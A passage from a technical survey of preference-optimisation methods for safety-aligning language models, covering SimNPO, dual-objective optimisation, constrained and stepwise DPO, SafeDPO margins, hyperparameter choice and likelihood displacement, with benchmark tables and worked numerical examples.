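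On the task of forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors, SimNPO raised the forgetting score from 0.79 to 0.99 (1 is ideal) and left general performance about the same, at 0.58 against 0.57. On a benchmark for unlearning the contents of books, it kept far more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, 48.27 against 23.71, though the original model had 67.01. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), however, reports that SimNPO often drifted and lost much of its general performance even with ordinary data in the mix, and notes that nothing in SimNPO limits the distance from the original model. Both findings are plausible, since a penalty that continues down to an absolute level can require large changes to a model that starts far above it.

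### Dual-objective optimisation

These penalties make unsafe text less likely but don't specify what should replace it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues address this in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (ICML 2025). They use the gradient of DPO to argue that its loss is a poor way to teach refusal, and replace it with one term that teaches refusal and another that unlearns harmful content.

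#### How the DPO gradient fails to teach refusal

In DPO, the refusal and the unsafe response share one gradient weight, so making the unsafe response less likely can be enough to nearly stop training on both. At $\beta=0.1$, a fall of 30 in the unsafe response's log-ratio reduces the weight to about 0.05, even if the refusal's probability has not changed since the start of training.

Another weakness of the difference $g_w-g_l$ appears if we model the choice among whole responses as a single softmax. The gradient of each log-probability contains a term that pushes down all the other responses, but these terms cancel in the difference. DPO therefore raises the refusal's logit, lowers that of the unsafe response in the pair, and leaves all other logits unchanged, including those of other unsafe responses.

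For example, a prompt may have one refusal and two unsafe answers. The preference pair contains the refusal and unsafe answer A, and $\beta=1$. Training raises the refusal's logit by 2 and lowers A's by 2.

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unsafe answer A | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Unsafe answer B | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The gap is now 4 and the gradient weight is 0.018, so DPO barely updates the model on this pair, even though the model still gives an unsafe answer 88% of the time. Ordinary supervised training on the refusal would still have a large gradient on the refusal's logit (1 minus the refusal's probability, or 0.88), and it would push B down too. The example exaggerates the problem, since a smaller $\beta$ delays the fading of the gradient and real responses share parameters, so training against A usually affects B as well. But it is consistent with the failed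 attempts to teach refusal to the Portuguese model described earlier.

#### The two terms

The refusal term also deals with a gap in the data. In an ordinary pair, the refusal begins at the first token, so the model is never trained to stop once it has started a harmful answer. Some attacks exploit this by making the response begin with a few compliant words, after which the model tends to continue the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the model to refuse after a partial unsafe answer.

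In their pairs the rejected response is the unsafe one, so write it as $y_t$, and write $y_t^{<k}$ for its opening tokens up to a cut-off $k$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dual}}=\mathbb E\Big[-\log\pi_\theta\big(y_w\mid x,\,y_t^{<k}\big)\;-\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho_t)\Big].$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on a refusal that follows an unsafe opening. With an empty opening it is just fine-tuning on refusals. The second is negative preference optimisation on the full unsafe response. The gradient is

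$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{dual}}=\mathbb E\Big[-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big(y_w\mid x,\,y_t^{<k}\big)+2\,\sigma(\beta\rho_t)\,g_t\Big].$$

(The gradient printed in the paper omits the factor 2. Anyone who codes it by hand from there will halve the unlearning relative to the refusal training.)

The gradient weight on the refusal no longer depends on the unsafe response, and it shrinks only as the refusal itself becomes likely. The two terms are also complementary, because unlearning makes the model less likely to begin a harmful answer, while the refusal term trains it to refuse when someone else has supplied the beginning.

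#### Weighting the tokens that carry the refusal

In a refusal of 40 tokens, perhaps the first few decide that the model will refuse, and the rest is polite explanation. Supervised training counts them all equally. The token-weighted version of dual-objective optimisation multiplies each token's loss by a weight $\omega_i$ based on a token-level reward:

$$-\sum_i\omega_i\,\log\pi_\theta\big(y_{w,i}\mid x,\,y_t^{<k},\,y_{w,<i}\big).$$

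Such a reward can be computed without a separate reward model, from the log-ratio between a model that already refuses well, for example after DPO, and the reference model. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Dividing a token's share by a temperature $\tau$ and exponentiating gives a positive weight. At $\tau=1$, a token to which the aligned model gives a probability of 0.8 and the reference model 0.2 has a weight of 4, and a token to which both give the same probability has a weight of 1. Both models are fixed, so the weights can be computed in one pass over the data before training. A cap on the weights is advisable because a token that is very unlikely under the reference model could get an enormous weight.

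#### What the tests found

Zhao and colleagues report much greater robustness to several kinds of attack, including unsafe openings, adversarial text added to the prompt and persuasion over several turns. Robustness also improved against attacks unlike the training data, and the token weights increased all these gains. Two other groups have since tested the token-weighted version as a baseline for their own methods, with more mixed results.

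In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained two instruction-tuned models on PKU-SafeRLHF, using each baseline's official scripts. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are sets of harmful requests, and the table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded. The other rows give percentage scores on tests of general ability.

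| Test | Llama 3 8B, untrained | DPO on safety labels | Token-weighted dual-objective | Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | DPO on safety labels | Token-weighted dual-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (lower is safer) | 7.50 | 5.67 | 2.81 | 13.83 | 18.33 | 0.51 |
| SORRY-Bench (lower is safer) | 34.15 | 14.83 | 30.46 | 41.88 | 40.91 | 15.00 |
| AlpacaEval, chat quality | 96.15 | 93.60 | 91.61 | 94.35 | 94.47 | 75.96 |
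| GSM8K, school mathematics | 75.44 | 62.55 | 71.11 | 81.65 | 80.67 | 57.85 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 27.55 | 22.85 | 20.11 | 74.80 | 74.27 | 37.15 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 63.79 | 57.78 | 62.50 | 71.71 | 71.35 | 70.25 |

On Qwen, the separate terms made the model much safer but halved its score on harder mathematics, even though the method mixes a large amount of general data into the training set to prevent such losses, as Niu and colleagues note. MMLU fell by only 1.5 points, so testing with multiple-choice questions alone would not have revealed the damage. DPO changed almost nothing on Qwen, which suggests that its settings hardly trained the model and that the comparison partly reflects different step sizes. On Llama, it is less clear which method did better. DPO did better on SORRY-Bench but worse on HarmBench, and it reduced the school mathematics score more.

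Safety improved less in *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026), which used Gemma 2 2B. The average success rate of ten ways of rewording harmful requests fell from 41.6% to 35.4%, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 9%. With the paper's own method, the success rate was 13.2% and over-refusal was 4%. This method trains with the ordinary DPO loss while temporarily switching off the neurons most responsible for refusing, so that the rest of the network has to learn to refuse. Its training data included 150 harmless XSTest prompts, which gave it an advantage on over-refusal. Still, a DPO loss produced the more robust model, so the weaknesses in DPO's gradient do not prevent it from teaching refusal.

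Both groups tested the refusal term, the penalty and the token weights together, so their results can't show which one caused the losses in mathematics.

### A penalty that switches on and off

A penalty that runs throughout training presses on examples the policy has already learned. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a gate to prevent this. The unwanted response here is $y_g$, the reference model's own greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the likeliest next token. The gate depends on the margin

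$$m=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbf 1[m<0]\,f(m)\,\mathcal L_{\text{pen}}(y_g).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[m<0]$ is 1 when the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and 0 otherwise. The factor $f(m)$ can be a constant or grow with the size of the error. Training treats both as fixed numbers and sends no gradient through them, so the policy is not directly rewarded for changing the indicator to 0. Sun calls the method DPOP, but that abbreviation usually refers to a different method, DPO-Positive.

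Sun tried three penalties on Llama 3 8B and measured general chat quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers. The main score is a win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO with penalization, SimNPO penalty | 46.35 |
| DPO with penalization, negative preference optimisation | 43.94 |
| Plain DPO | 41.84 |
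| DPO with penalization, unlikelihood | 41.36 |

Unlikelihood scored slightly below plain DPO, which is consistent with its penalising predictable tokens most heavily. The strongest baseline without a penalty was SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, at 44.01. On Gemma 2 9B, the SimNPO penalty reached 78.22, against 74.90 for the best baseline. Sun selected the settings on the same benchmark, so the margins are probably somewhat inflated. The five best SimNPO settings on Llama ranged from 46.35 to 43.52.

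None of this measures safety, which Sun leaves to future work. The greedy answer $y_g$ is often harmless. A well-behaved reference model's greedy answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, so penalising it would make refusals rarer. A safety version of the method should instead penalise a response labelled unsafe, or skip the penalty when a classifier finds $y_g$ safe.

The gate as written also has a flaw, because it compares raw log-probabilities, which are lower for longer texts, whereas DPO compares changes from the reference model. Suppose the preferred response has 250 tokens and the rejected one 150, with an average log-probability of $-1$ per token in both. The margin starts at $-100$. At $\beta=0.1$, the pair contributes little to DPO's gradient once the two log-ratios differ by 30, but the margin is then still $-70$ and the gate is open. With $f(m)=-m$, the best choice in Sun's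 experiments, the penalty would have a weight of 70. Using the implicit-reward gap or per-token averages in the gate would avoid this. Sun compared four choices of $f$, which scored between 44.17 and 46.35, but reports no run with the gate permanently open, so it is unknown whether the gate itself helps.

### What separation gains and loses

With a separate penalty term, a developer can increase the penalty on unsafe responses without changing how strongly the model learns its refusals, and can give each term its own data. Unsafe responses no longer need a matching preferred response, which helps when a safety team has thousands of flagged outputs and few good answers to go with them. DPO can also provide some of this control. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pairs but adjusts the strength of the updates for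 the preferred and rejected responses according to how well the model understands each one. It reports better safety with competitive general ability.

Putting the penalty in a separate term loses the link to a single KL-regularised problem. With a safety margin on the original labels, $C$ translates directly into the odds of an unsafe response under the optimal policy, but a separate coefficient $\lambda$ has no such interpretation. The role of $\beta$ also changes. In dual-objective optimisation it sets how soon the unlearning fades, rather than how closely the policy as a whole follows the reference model.

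The lost link can also make the optimum worse. Suppose we add negative preference optimisation to plain DPO for the earlier prompt, which has a safe answer, a refusal and an unsafe answer. If the dataset compares only the safe answer with the unsafe one, DPO constrains only the gap between them, while the penalty keeps falling as the unsafe answer becomes less likely. The policy can lower the total loss by driving the probabilities of both answers towards zero and moving that probability to the refusal, or in a real model to text that appears nowhere in the data. By contrast, the penalised reward with $C=3$ gave the safe answer a probability of 68%.

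Dual-objective optimisation avoids that outcome because its refusal term directly raises the probability of the preferred response. That term is minimised when the model refuses every prompt in the harmful set with probability 1, even where a careful, safe answer would have been useful. How much the model also refuses harmless requests depends on the ordinary data in the mix and on any term that keeps the policy near the reference model.

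## Choosing how large the penalty should be

Every penalty described so far has a strength that the developer must choose: $C$ or $\Delta$ for a margin, $\gamma$ for a third response, $\lambda$ for a separate term. If the penalty is too weak, the model keeps answering dangerous requests, and if it is too strong, the model becomes less helpful or its text degenerates. Some methods start from a limit on harm and calculate the weight that meets it. Otherwise, the developer sets different weights by hand and compares the resulting models.

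### From a limit on harm to a weight

The constrained problem behind Safe RLHF maximises reward minus the KL term while keeping the average cost at or below a limit $\tau$. For any multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$, and the best value of the objective is

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-\tau)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

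This is the dual function. It is the quantity $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the DPO derivation, with a penalised reward in place of $r$, averaged over prompts. It is convex, and its slope is

$$D'(\lambda)=\tau-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}[c(x,y)].$$

When the average cost is above the limit, the slope is negative, so gradient descent raises $\lambda$. The minimum is at the value of $\lambda$ where the optimal policy just meets the limit, or at zero if the policy meets it without a penalty. This works as long as some policy stays strictly below the limit, as a policy that always refuses normally does.

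If the cost in the earlier three-response example is the yes-or-no safety label, the multiplier is the penalty $C$ and the average cost is the probability of the unsafe answer. At $C=3$, that probability is 15%. With a limit of 5%, the slope there is $0.05-0.15=-0.10$, so $C$ has to rise to reach the minimum, which is at $C=4.2$.

### Constrained DPO

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the dual function by gradient descent, training a policy at each value of $\lambda$ they try. The method needs a reward model and a cost model, for which they use two public 7-billion-parameter models.

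1. Score both responses of every training pair once with the two models.
2. For the current $\lambda$, which starts at 0.5, mark the response with the higher $r-\lambda c$ as preferred.
3. Run DPO on the relabelled pairs.
4. Sample four responses to each of 1,000 training prompts and average their costs.
5. Add 0.04 times the excess over $\tau$ to $\lambda$, or subtract if the average is below $\tau$, and return to step 2.

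After 15 rounds, they keep the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit. Training changes only small adapter weights, so one 40 GB GPU is enough. In their run on Llama 2 7B with $\tau=0$, $\lambda$ settled near 0.4.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on reward alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
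| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda=0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

The last model is optimal for the problem as stated, as Liu and colleagues say, but it is not safe. Individual costs vary around the average of −0.58 with a spread of 16.7, so unless the distribution is very lopsided, close to half of the responses have a positive cost and count as harmful. The model's response to a question about how to smuggle goods across a border describes scouting a route and removing identifying marks, while the $\lambda=1$ model's response warns of criminal penalties and explains permits and customs clearance.

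The algorithm worked correctly, but the limit $\tau$ was wrong because very safe responses had offset harmful ones in the average cost. Setting $\tau$ well below zero would help. Using the safety label as the cost would be better, because the average would then be the share of unsafe responses, and an extremely safe response would count no more than any other safe one.

The relabelling in step 2 also departs from the proof, which assumes that each label is drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always label the higher-scoring response as preferred, so $\lambda$ has an effect only when it changes which response scores higher. If one response has 2 more reward and 4 more cost than the other, the label flips when $\lambda$ passes 0.5, and raising $\lambda$ further doesn't change it. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore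 orders every pair by cost alone, and increasing it beyond that point has no effect.

### Calculating the weight before training

The dual function is an average over responses from the reference model, so estimating it does not require training a policy at every $\lambda$. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this to find $\lambda$ before training, so they train the policy only once. They also point out that the update in constrained DPO can push $\lambda$ below zero, where it would reward harm; clipping $\lambda$ at zero prevents this.

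Suppose we sample several responses to each prompt and give the $i$-th one reward $r_i$ and cost $c_i$. For any $\lambda$, the predicted average cost on that prompt is

$$\hat c(\lambda)=\sum_i w_i\,c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp((r_i-\lambda c_i)/\beta)}{\sum_j\exp((r_j-\lambda c_j)/\beta)}.$$

The average cost over prompts is the quantity to compare with $\tau$. This average never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so even trial and error on the saved scores quickly finds the right $\lambda$. Huang and colleagues state the limit as a required improvement over the reference model, which is sensible because a reward or cost learned from comparisons has no reliable absolute level.

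They describe two versions. MoCAN, the model-based one, needs a reward model and a cost model:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score them. The experiments used 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. Find the $\lambda$ that meets the required improvement.
3. Relabel the training pairs by random draws from the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r-\lambda c$, then run DPO once.

PeCAN needs only preference data, but it takes three DPO runs:

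1. Train one model on the helpfulness labels and another on the harmlessness labels.
2. Use their implicit rewards as the helpfulness and safety scores of responses sampled from the reference model, and find $\lambda$ from those.
3. Relabel the pairs with the combined score and train the final policy.

Huang and colleagues ran MoCAN with eight targets for the change in average safety score, from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 5.4. The trained models came close to the predictions. When GPT-4 judged the answers, MoCAN was the safest of the compared methods at any given level of helpfulness. PeCAN did slightly worse, mainly because the implicit rewards of its two preliminary models were inaccurate.

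The estimate can fail when the weights $w_i$ concentrate on very few responses. At $\beta=0.1$, a response whose penalised reward is 1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a single sample may decide the result for a prompt. This fits Huang and colleagues' observation that the calculated $\lambda$ settled with about 600 prompts but, under strict limits, came out too high when they sampled fewer than about 100 responses per prompt. A useful check is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which estimates how many responses contribute. If it is close to 1 for most prompts, the predicted cost is not much better than a guess.

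The calculation also assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, argue that one-shot methods therefore miss the optimum for a network's actual parameters, while methods that alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier often fail to converge. They propose an iterative method based on the dual function.

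Kim and colleagues tested both versions with the official code and a different cost model from the one used for MoCAN's labels. On their helpfulness scale, the supervised model scores 0 and a model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCAN, $\lambda=0.1$ | 5.97 | 40.50 |
| MoCAN, $\lambda=0.5$ | 6.51 | 40.13 |
| MoCAN, $\lambda=0.9$ | 6.02 | 45.13 |
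| MoCAN, $\lambda=2.0$ | 5.97 | 49.75 |
| PeCAN, $\lambda=0.15$ | 5.35 | 48.38 |
| PeCAN, $\lambda=1.0$ | 0.85 | 87.88 |
| PeCAN, $\lambda=3.2$ | 0.61 | 90.63 |
| SafeDPO, $\Delta=10$ | 4.86 | 97.24 |

MoCAN was hardly safer at $\lambda=2$ than at 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with the original study's accurate predictions. The comparison with SafeDPO isn't quite even, since SafeDPO started from a model with extra fine-tuning on the same dataset. Still, those predictions were of one cost model's scores, and the same model supplied the training labels. Meeting a limit on its scores does not guarantee that another judge will rate the responses as safe.

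### Stepwise alignment

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid scoring models altogether. Their method, SACPO, relies on the fact that the exponential in the optimal policy splits into two factors:

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}\Big)}_{\text{policy trained for helpfulness}}\times\exp\!\Big(\frac{-c}{\beta/\lambda}\Big).$$

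The second factor has the same form as the solution of an ordinary DPO problem in which the reward is $-c$, the strength is $\beta/\lambda$ and the reference model is the policy already trained for helpfulness. The steps follow directly:

1. Run DPO on helpfulness comparisons with strength $\beta$.
2. Freeze the result and make it the new reference model.
3. Run DPO on harmlessness comparisons with strength $\beta/\lambda$.

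The datasets don't have to share prompts, and each stage can use its own loss. A developer can also start at step 2 with a model that someone else has trained for helpfulness.

Here the multiplier makes the gradient weight on a pair shrink more slowly as the log-ratio gap grows. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=10$, the safety stage has a strength of 0.01, so the weight falls to 0.1 only when the gap reaches 220. At a strength of 0.1, it would fall that far at a gap of 22.

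These steps do not determine $\lambda$, however. Wachi and colleagues advise against updating it during training because each update requires evaluating a language model, which is slow and noisy. They instead tried a range of values for $\beta/\lambda$ and found that changing this ratio traded off the model's helpfulness against its harmlessness.

They also propose P-SACPO, a search that needs less compute. It runs the safety stage once, with $\lambda$ deliberately too large, and then averages the parameters of that model with those of the helpfulness-only model. In the experiments, the safer model had a weight of 25%, 50% or 75% in the average. Each mixture can be evaluated without further training. No theorem relates a given mixture to a value of $\lambda$, so the developer has to choose a mixture by its measured behaviour.

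SACPO with DPO in both stages beat Safe RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, when both started from the same Alpaca model. The harmlessness stage reduced helpfulness only slightly. Replacing DPO in that stage with KTO, a loss for single responses marked good or bad, gave much worse results, and Wachi and colleagues guessed that KTO is poorly suited to safety training. The order of the stages makes no difference in theory, and reversing it gave mostly comparable models, though with a visible gap at $\beta/\lambda=0.01$. The harmlessness test had only 83 prompts, so small differences in these results are weak evidence.

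### The size of a hand-set margin

A safety margin $\Delta$ requires neither scoring models nor a second stage, but its value is harder to interpret. When a pair has a safe winner and an unsafe loser, its gradient weight stays above one half until the implicit-reward gap reaches $\Delta$, which corresponds to a log-ratio gap of $\Delta/\beta$. At the default settings of Kim and colleagues, $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=10$, that log-ratio gap is 100.

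The table uses $\beta=0.1$. The last column shows the probability of a typical token in the unsafe response, as a fraction of its original value, when the weight reaches one half. It assumes that the unsafe response has 200 tokens and that the probability of the safe response does not change.

| $\Delta$ | First weight | Gap at weight 0.5 | Gap at weight 0.1 | Token probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
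| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 22 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 20 | 42 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 50 | 72 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 100 | 122 | 61% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 200 | 222 | 37% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 500 | 522 | 8% |

Increasing the margin can at most double the first update. It mainly changes how long the pair keeps influencing training. Margins of 10 and 50 produce practically identical training until the gap is around 70, where the weight at $\Delta=10$ has fallen to 0.95. The choice between them makes no practical difference in a short run that never reaches that gap.

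### Sweeps over the margin

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with $\Delta$ set to 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The harmless ratio was high at every setting. Even at $\Delta=0$, safety and helpfulness were comparable to those of Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 10. With $\Delta$ fixed at 10, models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters had harmless ratios between 95.5% and 97.9%.

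At $\Delta=50$, helpfulness got worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a gradient weight stuck near 1, which they compare to unlikelihood training. (Gradient ascent on the rejected response is a closer comparison, because the token-level unlikelihood penalty fades as a token becomes less likely.) The initial weight can't be the whole explanation, since it is also almost 1 at $\Delta=10$. The difference has to arise later, when the updates fade at $\Delta=10$ but not at $\Delta=50$. This implies that many pairs in their runs passed a gap of about 70, which would be well into the range where an ordinary DPO update has almost vanished.

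Nguyen and colleagues tested eight values of the BSO margin $C$, from 5 to 50, on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Small values kept helpfulness high but barely improved safety. The best balance came at $C=30$, where the harmless ratio was slightly above SafeDPO's. At 40 and above, the model became both less helpful and less harmless.

Copying the value of 30 into SafeDPO would be a mistake. BSO gives much more weight to pairs that are behind their target, and its published settings list $C$ but not $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, $C=30$ would put the target at a log-ratio gap of 300. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the best setting can vary with the model and dataset. But each of their runs took about 20 minutes on one H200 GPU, so a new sweep of eight values at this scale would take less than three hours.

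#### Why strong reweighting collapsed

BSO's weight function also has a shape parameter $\lambda$, which is not a multiplier. With $C=30$, Nguyen and colleagues found that results were best at $\lambda=0.2$ and declined gradually at 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.6 and 1.0, helpfulness and harmlessness both collapsed. They conclude that the large weights on pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser had begun to distort the optimisation.

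The weight formula, $(R^{1+\lambda}+R^{-\lambda})/4$, suggests another cause. Nguyen and colleagues analyse it at $R=1$ and as $R$ grows, but $R$ shrinks towards zero when the policy has learned a pair well, and the second term then dominates. The table shows the weight at different distances of the implicit-reward gap above or below its target. The target is $C$ for a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser, and 0 for a pair of safe responses.

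| Gap minus target | DPO weight | BSO, $\lambda=0.2$ | BSO, $\lambda=0.6$ | BSO, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 101 | 745 | 5,507 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.68 | 5.0 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.8 | 101 | 5,507 |

In DPO, a pair stops affecting the policy once the policy has learned it well, whereas BSO gives the pair more weight the better the policy has learned it. For $\lambda=0.6$, the weight grows about 20 times for every 5 points the gap widens. Comparisons that prefer the other response would counter this push, but after relabelling no mixed pair has any, and a dataset with one label per pair has few for the other pairs. Gradient clipping limits the size of each step but does not stop the push. Anyone using this loss should therefore keep $\lambda$ small, or cap the weight once a pair has passed its target.

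### Separating the margin from the relabelling

The earlier ablation showed that the swapped pairs account for most of SafeDPO's safety at $\Delta=10$. Kim and colleagues also tested the margin at other values and with other labels by adding it to DPO on three datasets without swapping any pairs. The filtered dataset leaves out every pair whose preferred response is unsafe. Each cell gives the harmless ratio in per cent, followed by helpfulness.

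| Training labels | $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=2$ | $\Delta=5$ | $\Delta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 38.6 / 10.00 | 43.8 / 9.98 | 49.5 / 9.60 | 51.6 / 9.18 |
| Helpfulness, filtered | 50.5 / 9.04 | 56.0 / 8.84 | 60.5 / 8.90 | 62.1 / 8.82 |
| Harmlessness | 76.8 / 1.04 | 86.3 / 1.62 | 90.1 / 3.11 | 93.9 / 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | – | – | – | 97.2 / 4.86 |

On the helpfulness labels, the margin works mostly by almost eliminating the influence of pairs in which an unsafe response was preferred to a safe one. A margin of 10 reduces the initial weight of each such pair to about 0.00005. The filtered dataset removes these pairs completely. It also removes pairs of two unsafe responses, on which the margin has no effect. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses probably explains most of the difference between 51.6% and 62.1%, because each one trains the model to give the more helpful of two harmful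 answers.

The harmlessness labels always or nearly always put the safe response first in mixed pairs, so no swap is necessary. On this dataset, the margin raised the harmless ratio by 17 points, more than on either of the other datasets, and also made the model more helpful. This is likely because harmlessness rankings between two safe answers favour the more cautious one, and the margin reduces the relative influence of those rankings on training. SafeDPO ranks those pairs by helpfulness, which would explain its higher helpfulness score at a similar level of safety.

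A margin is therefore worth adding once the labels point the right way, but it cannot make up for labels that reward harmful answers.

### A procedure for choosing the value

These steps are for a loss with a safety margin on relabelled pairs, since that is where the published sweeps give the most guidance.

1. **Decide how much harm is acceptable before training.** State it as a share of unsafe responses on a fixed set of dangerous prompts, and set a second limit for refusals of harmless ones. The set has to be large enough to tell the candidates apart. At a harmless ratio of 97%, the standard error is about 2 points with 83 prompts and 0.3 with 3,000.

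2. **Fix $\beta$ and the form of the log-ratio.** The target gap is $\Delta/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles it. In a length-normalised loss with $\beta=25$, a margin of 10 corresponds to a gap of 0.4 per token.

3. **Correct the labels and train with $\Delta=0$.** Swap and drop pairs by SafeDPO's rule. If this model meets both limits, it needs no margin.

4. **Measure the log-ratio gap on held-out mixed pairs.** If the typical gap at the end of training is 40 and $\beta=0.1$, then $\Delta=5$ already keeps the weight above 0.7 throughout. A larger margin would add little in a run of the same length, and more data or more training steps would be a better investment.

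5. **Try $\Delta=2$, 5 and 10 at $\beta=0.1$, or the same $\Delta/\beta$ at another strength.** Keep the smallest value that meets the harm limit. Going beyond 10 makes sense only if safety is still improving and helpfulness has held up, and none of the SafeDPO results give a reason to go beyond 20.

6. **If no value meets both limits, look at the data before raising the penalty further.** Read the harmful responses that remain and check whether the training set has a safe answer to similar requests. Averaging the parameters with those of a more helpful model, as in P-SACPO, is a cheap way to recover some helpfulness if the model is safe but refuses too much.

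7. **Confirm the choice on new prompts with a different judge.** A sweep selects the setting that did best on one set of prompts under one scorer, so its winning score is likely to be too high. Train the chosen setting again with another random seed, too. If the two runs differ by more than neighbouring values of $\Delta$ did, the sweep has not identified a best value, and the smaller margin is the safer choice.

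## How training goes wrong and which terms steady it

Papers on DPO use "instability" for at least four problems, which have different causes. A term that fixes one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Training the chosen setting again with a new random seed tests for only one of them.

| Problem | What to monitor | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to settings and random seed | Harmless ratio and over-refusal, for two or more seeds and for neighbouring values of $\beta$ and the penalty | Seeds differ by as much as the methods under comparison |
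| Falling probability of preferred responses | Average log-ratio of $y_w$ on held-out pairs, logged separately from the gap | The log-ratio keeps falling while the gap grows |
| Degenerate or uniform output | Sampled responses to new prompts, and the average log-probability of the likeliest next token | Repeated phrases, one stock refusal for everything, or a log-probability climbing towards zero |
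| Exploding or vanishing gradients | Gradient norm before clipping, and the spread of gradient weights | The norm exceeds the clipping limit at nearly every step, or most weights are near zero while the model still answers harmful requests |

The loss curve can't show whether a model has learned to refuse, and it is also a poor guide to most of these problems. The loss can fall smoothly while the preferred responses become less likely and the output gets worse.

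### How both responses can lose probability

Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the preferred responses, can occur even with a single prompt and a one-word answer. Suppose the model should prefer "No" to "Never". It scores each word by the inner product of the word's vector with a hidden state that encodes the prompt. Let the vectors be $(2,1)$ for "No", $(3,0)$ for "Never" and $(-2,1)$ for "Yes", so the first coordinate roughly measures how negative the word's meaning is.

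If training changes only the hidden state, a DPO step moves it in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is $(-1,1)$. Each word's score then changes by the inner product of its vector with that direction, which is $-1$ for "No", $-3$ for "Never" and $+3$ for "Yes". With $\beta=1$, the probabilities change as follows.

| | Start | After half a unit | After one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
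| "Never" (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The loss drops by about four fifths, but the model now gives the wrong answer. "Never" is the more negative of the two words, so moving the model away from it moves the model towards "Yes".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real language models. Using prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement, they fine-tuned three models on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt at a time. The probability of the preferred word fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, conflicts between training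 examples or the initial fine-tuning. Conflicts between examples cannot explain the single-prompt results, and the results were similar without the initial fine-tuning and when IPO replaced DPO.

The fall can also be harmless. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability moved to the same word with different capitals or spacing. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. *AIPO* (2024) describes a DPO variant whose performance improved even though both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. A falling log-ratio is therefore a reason to read samples from the model before deciding whether the run has failed.

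### When training to refuse made models comply

The most important result for safety comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues trained models only to refuse. They took harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, sampled two answers to each from the model itself, and had a judge model mark each answer as a refusal or not. They labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals, used a reward model to break ties, and then ran ordinary DPO.

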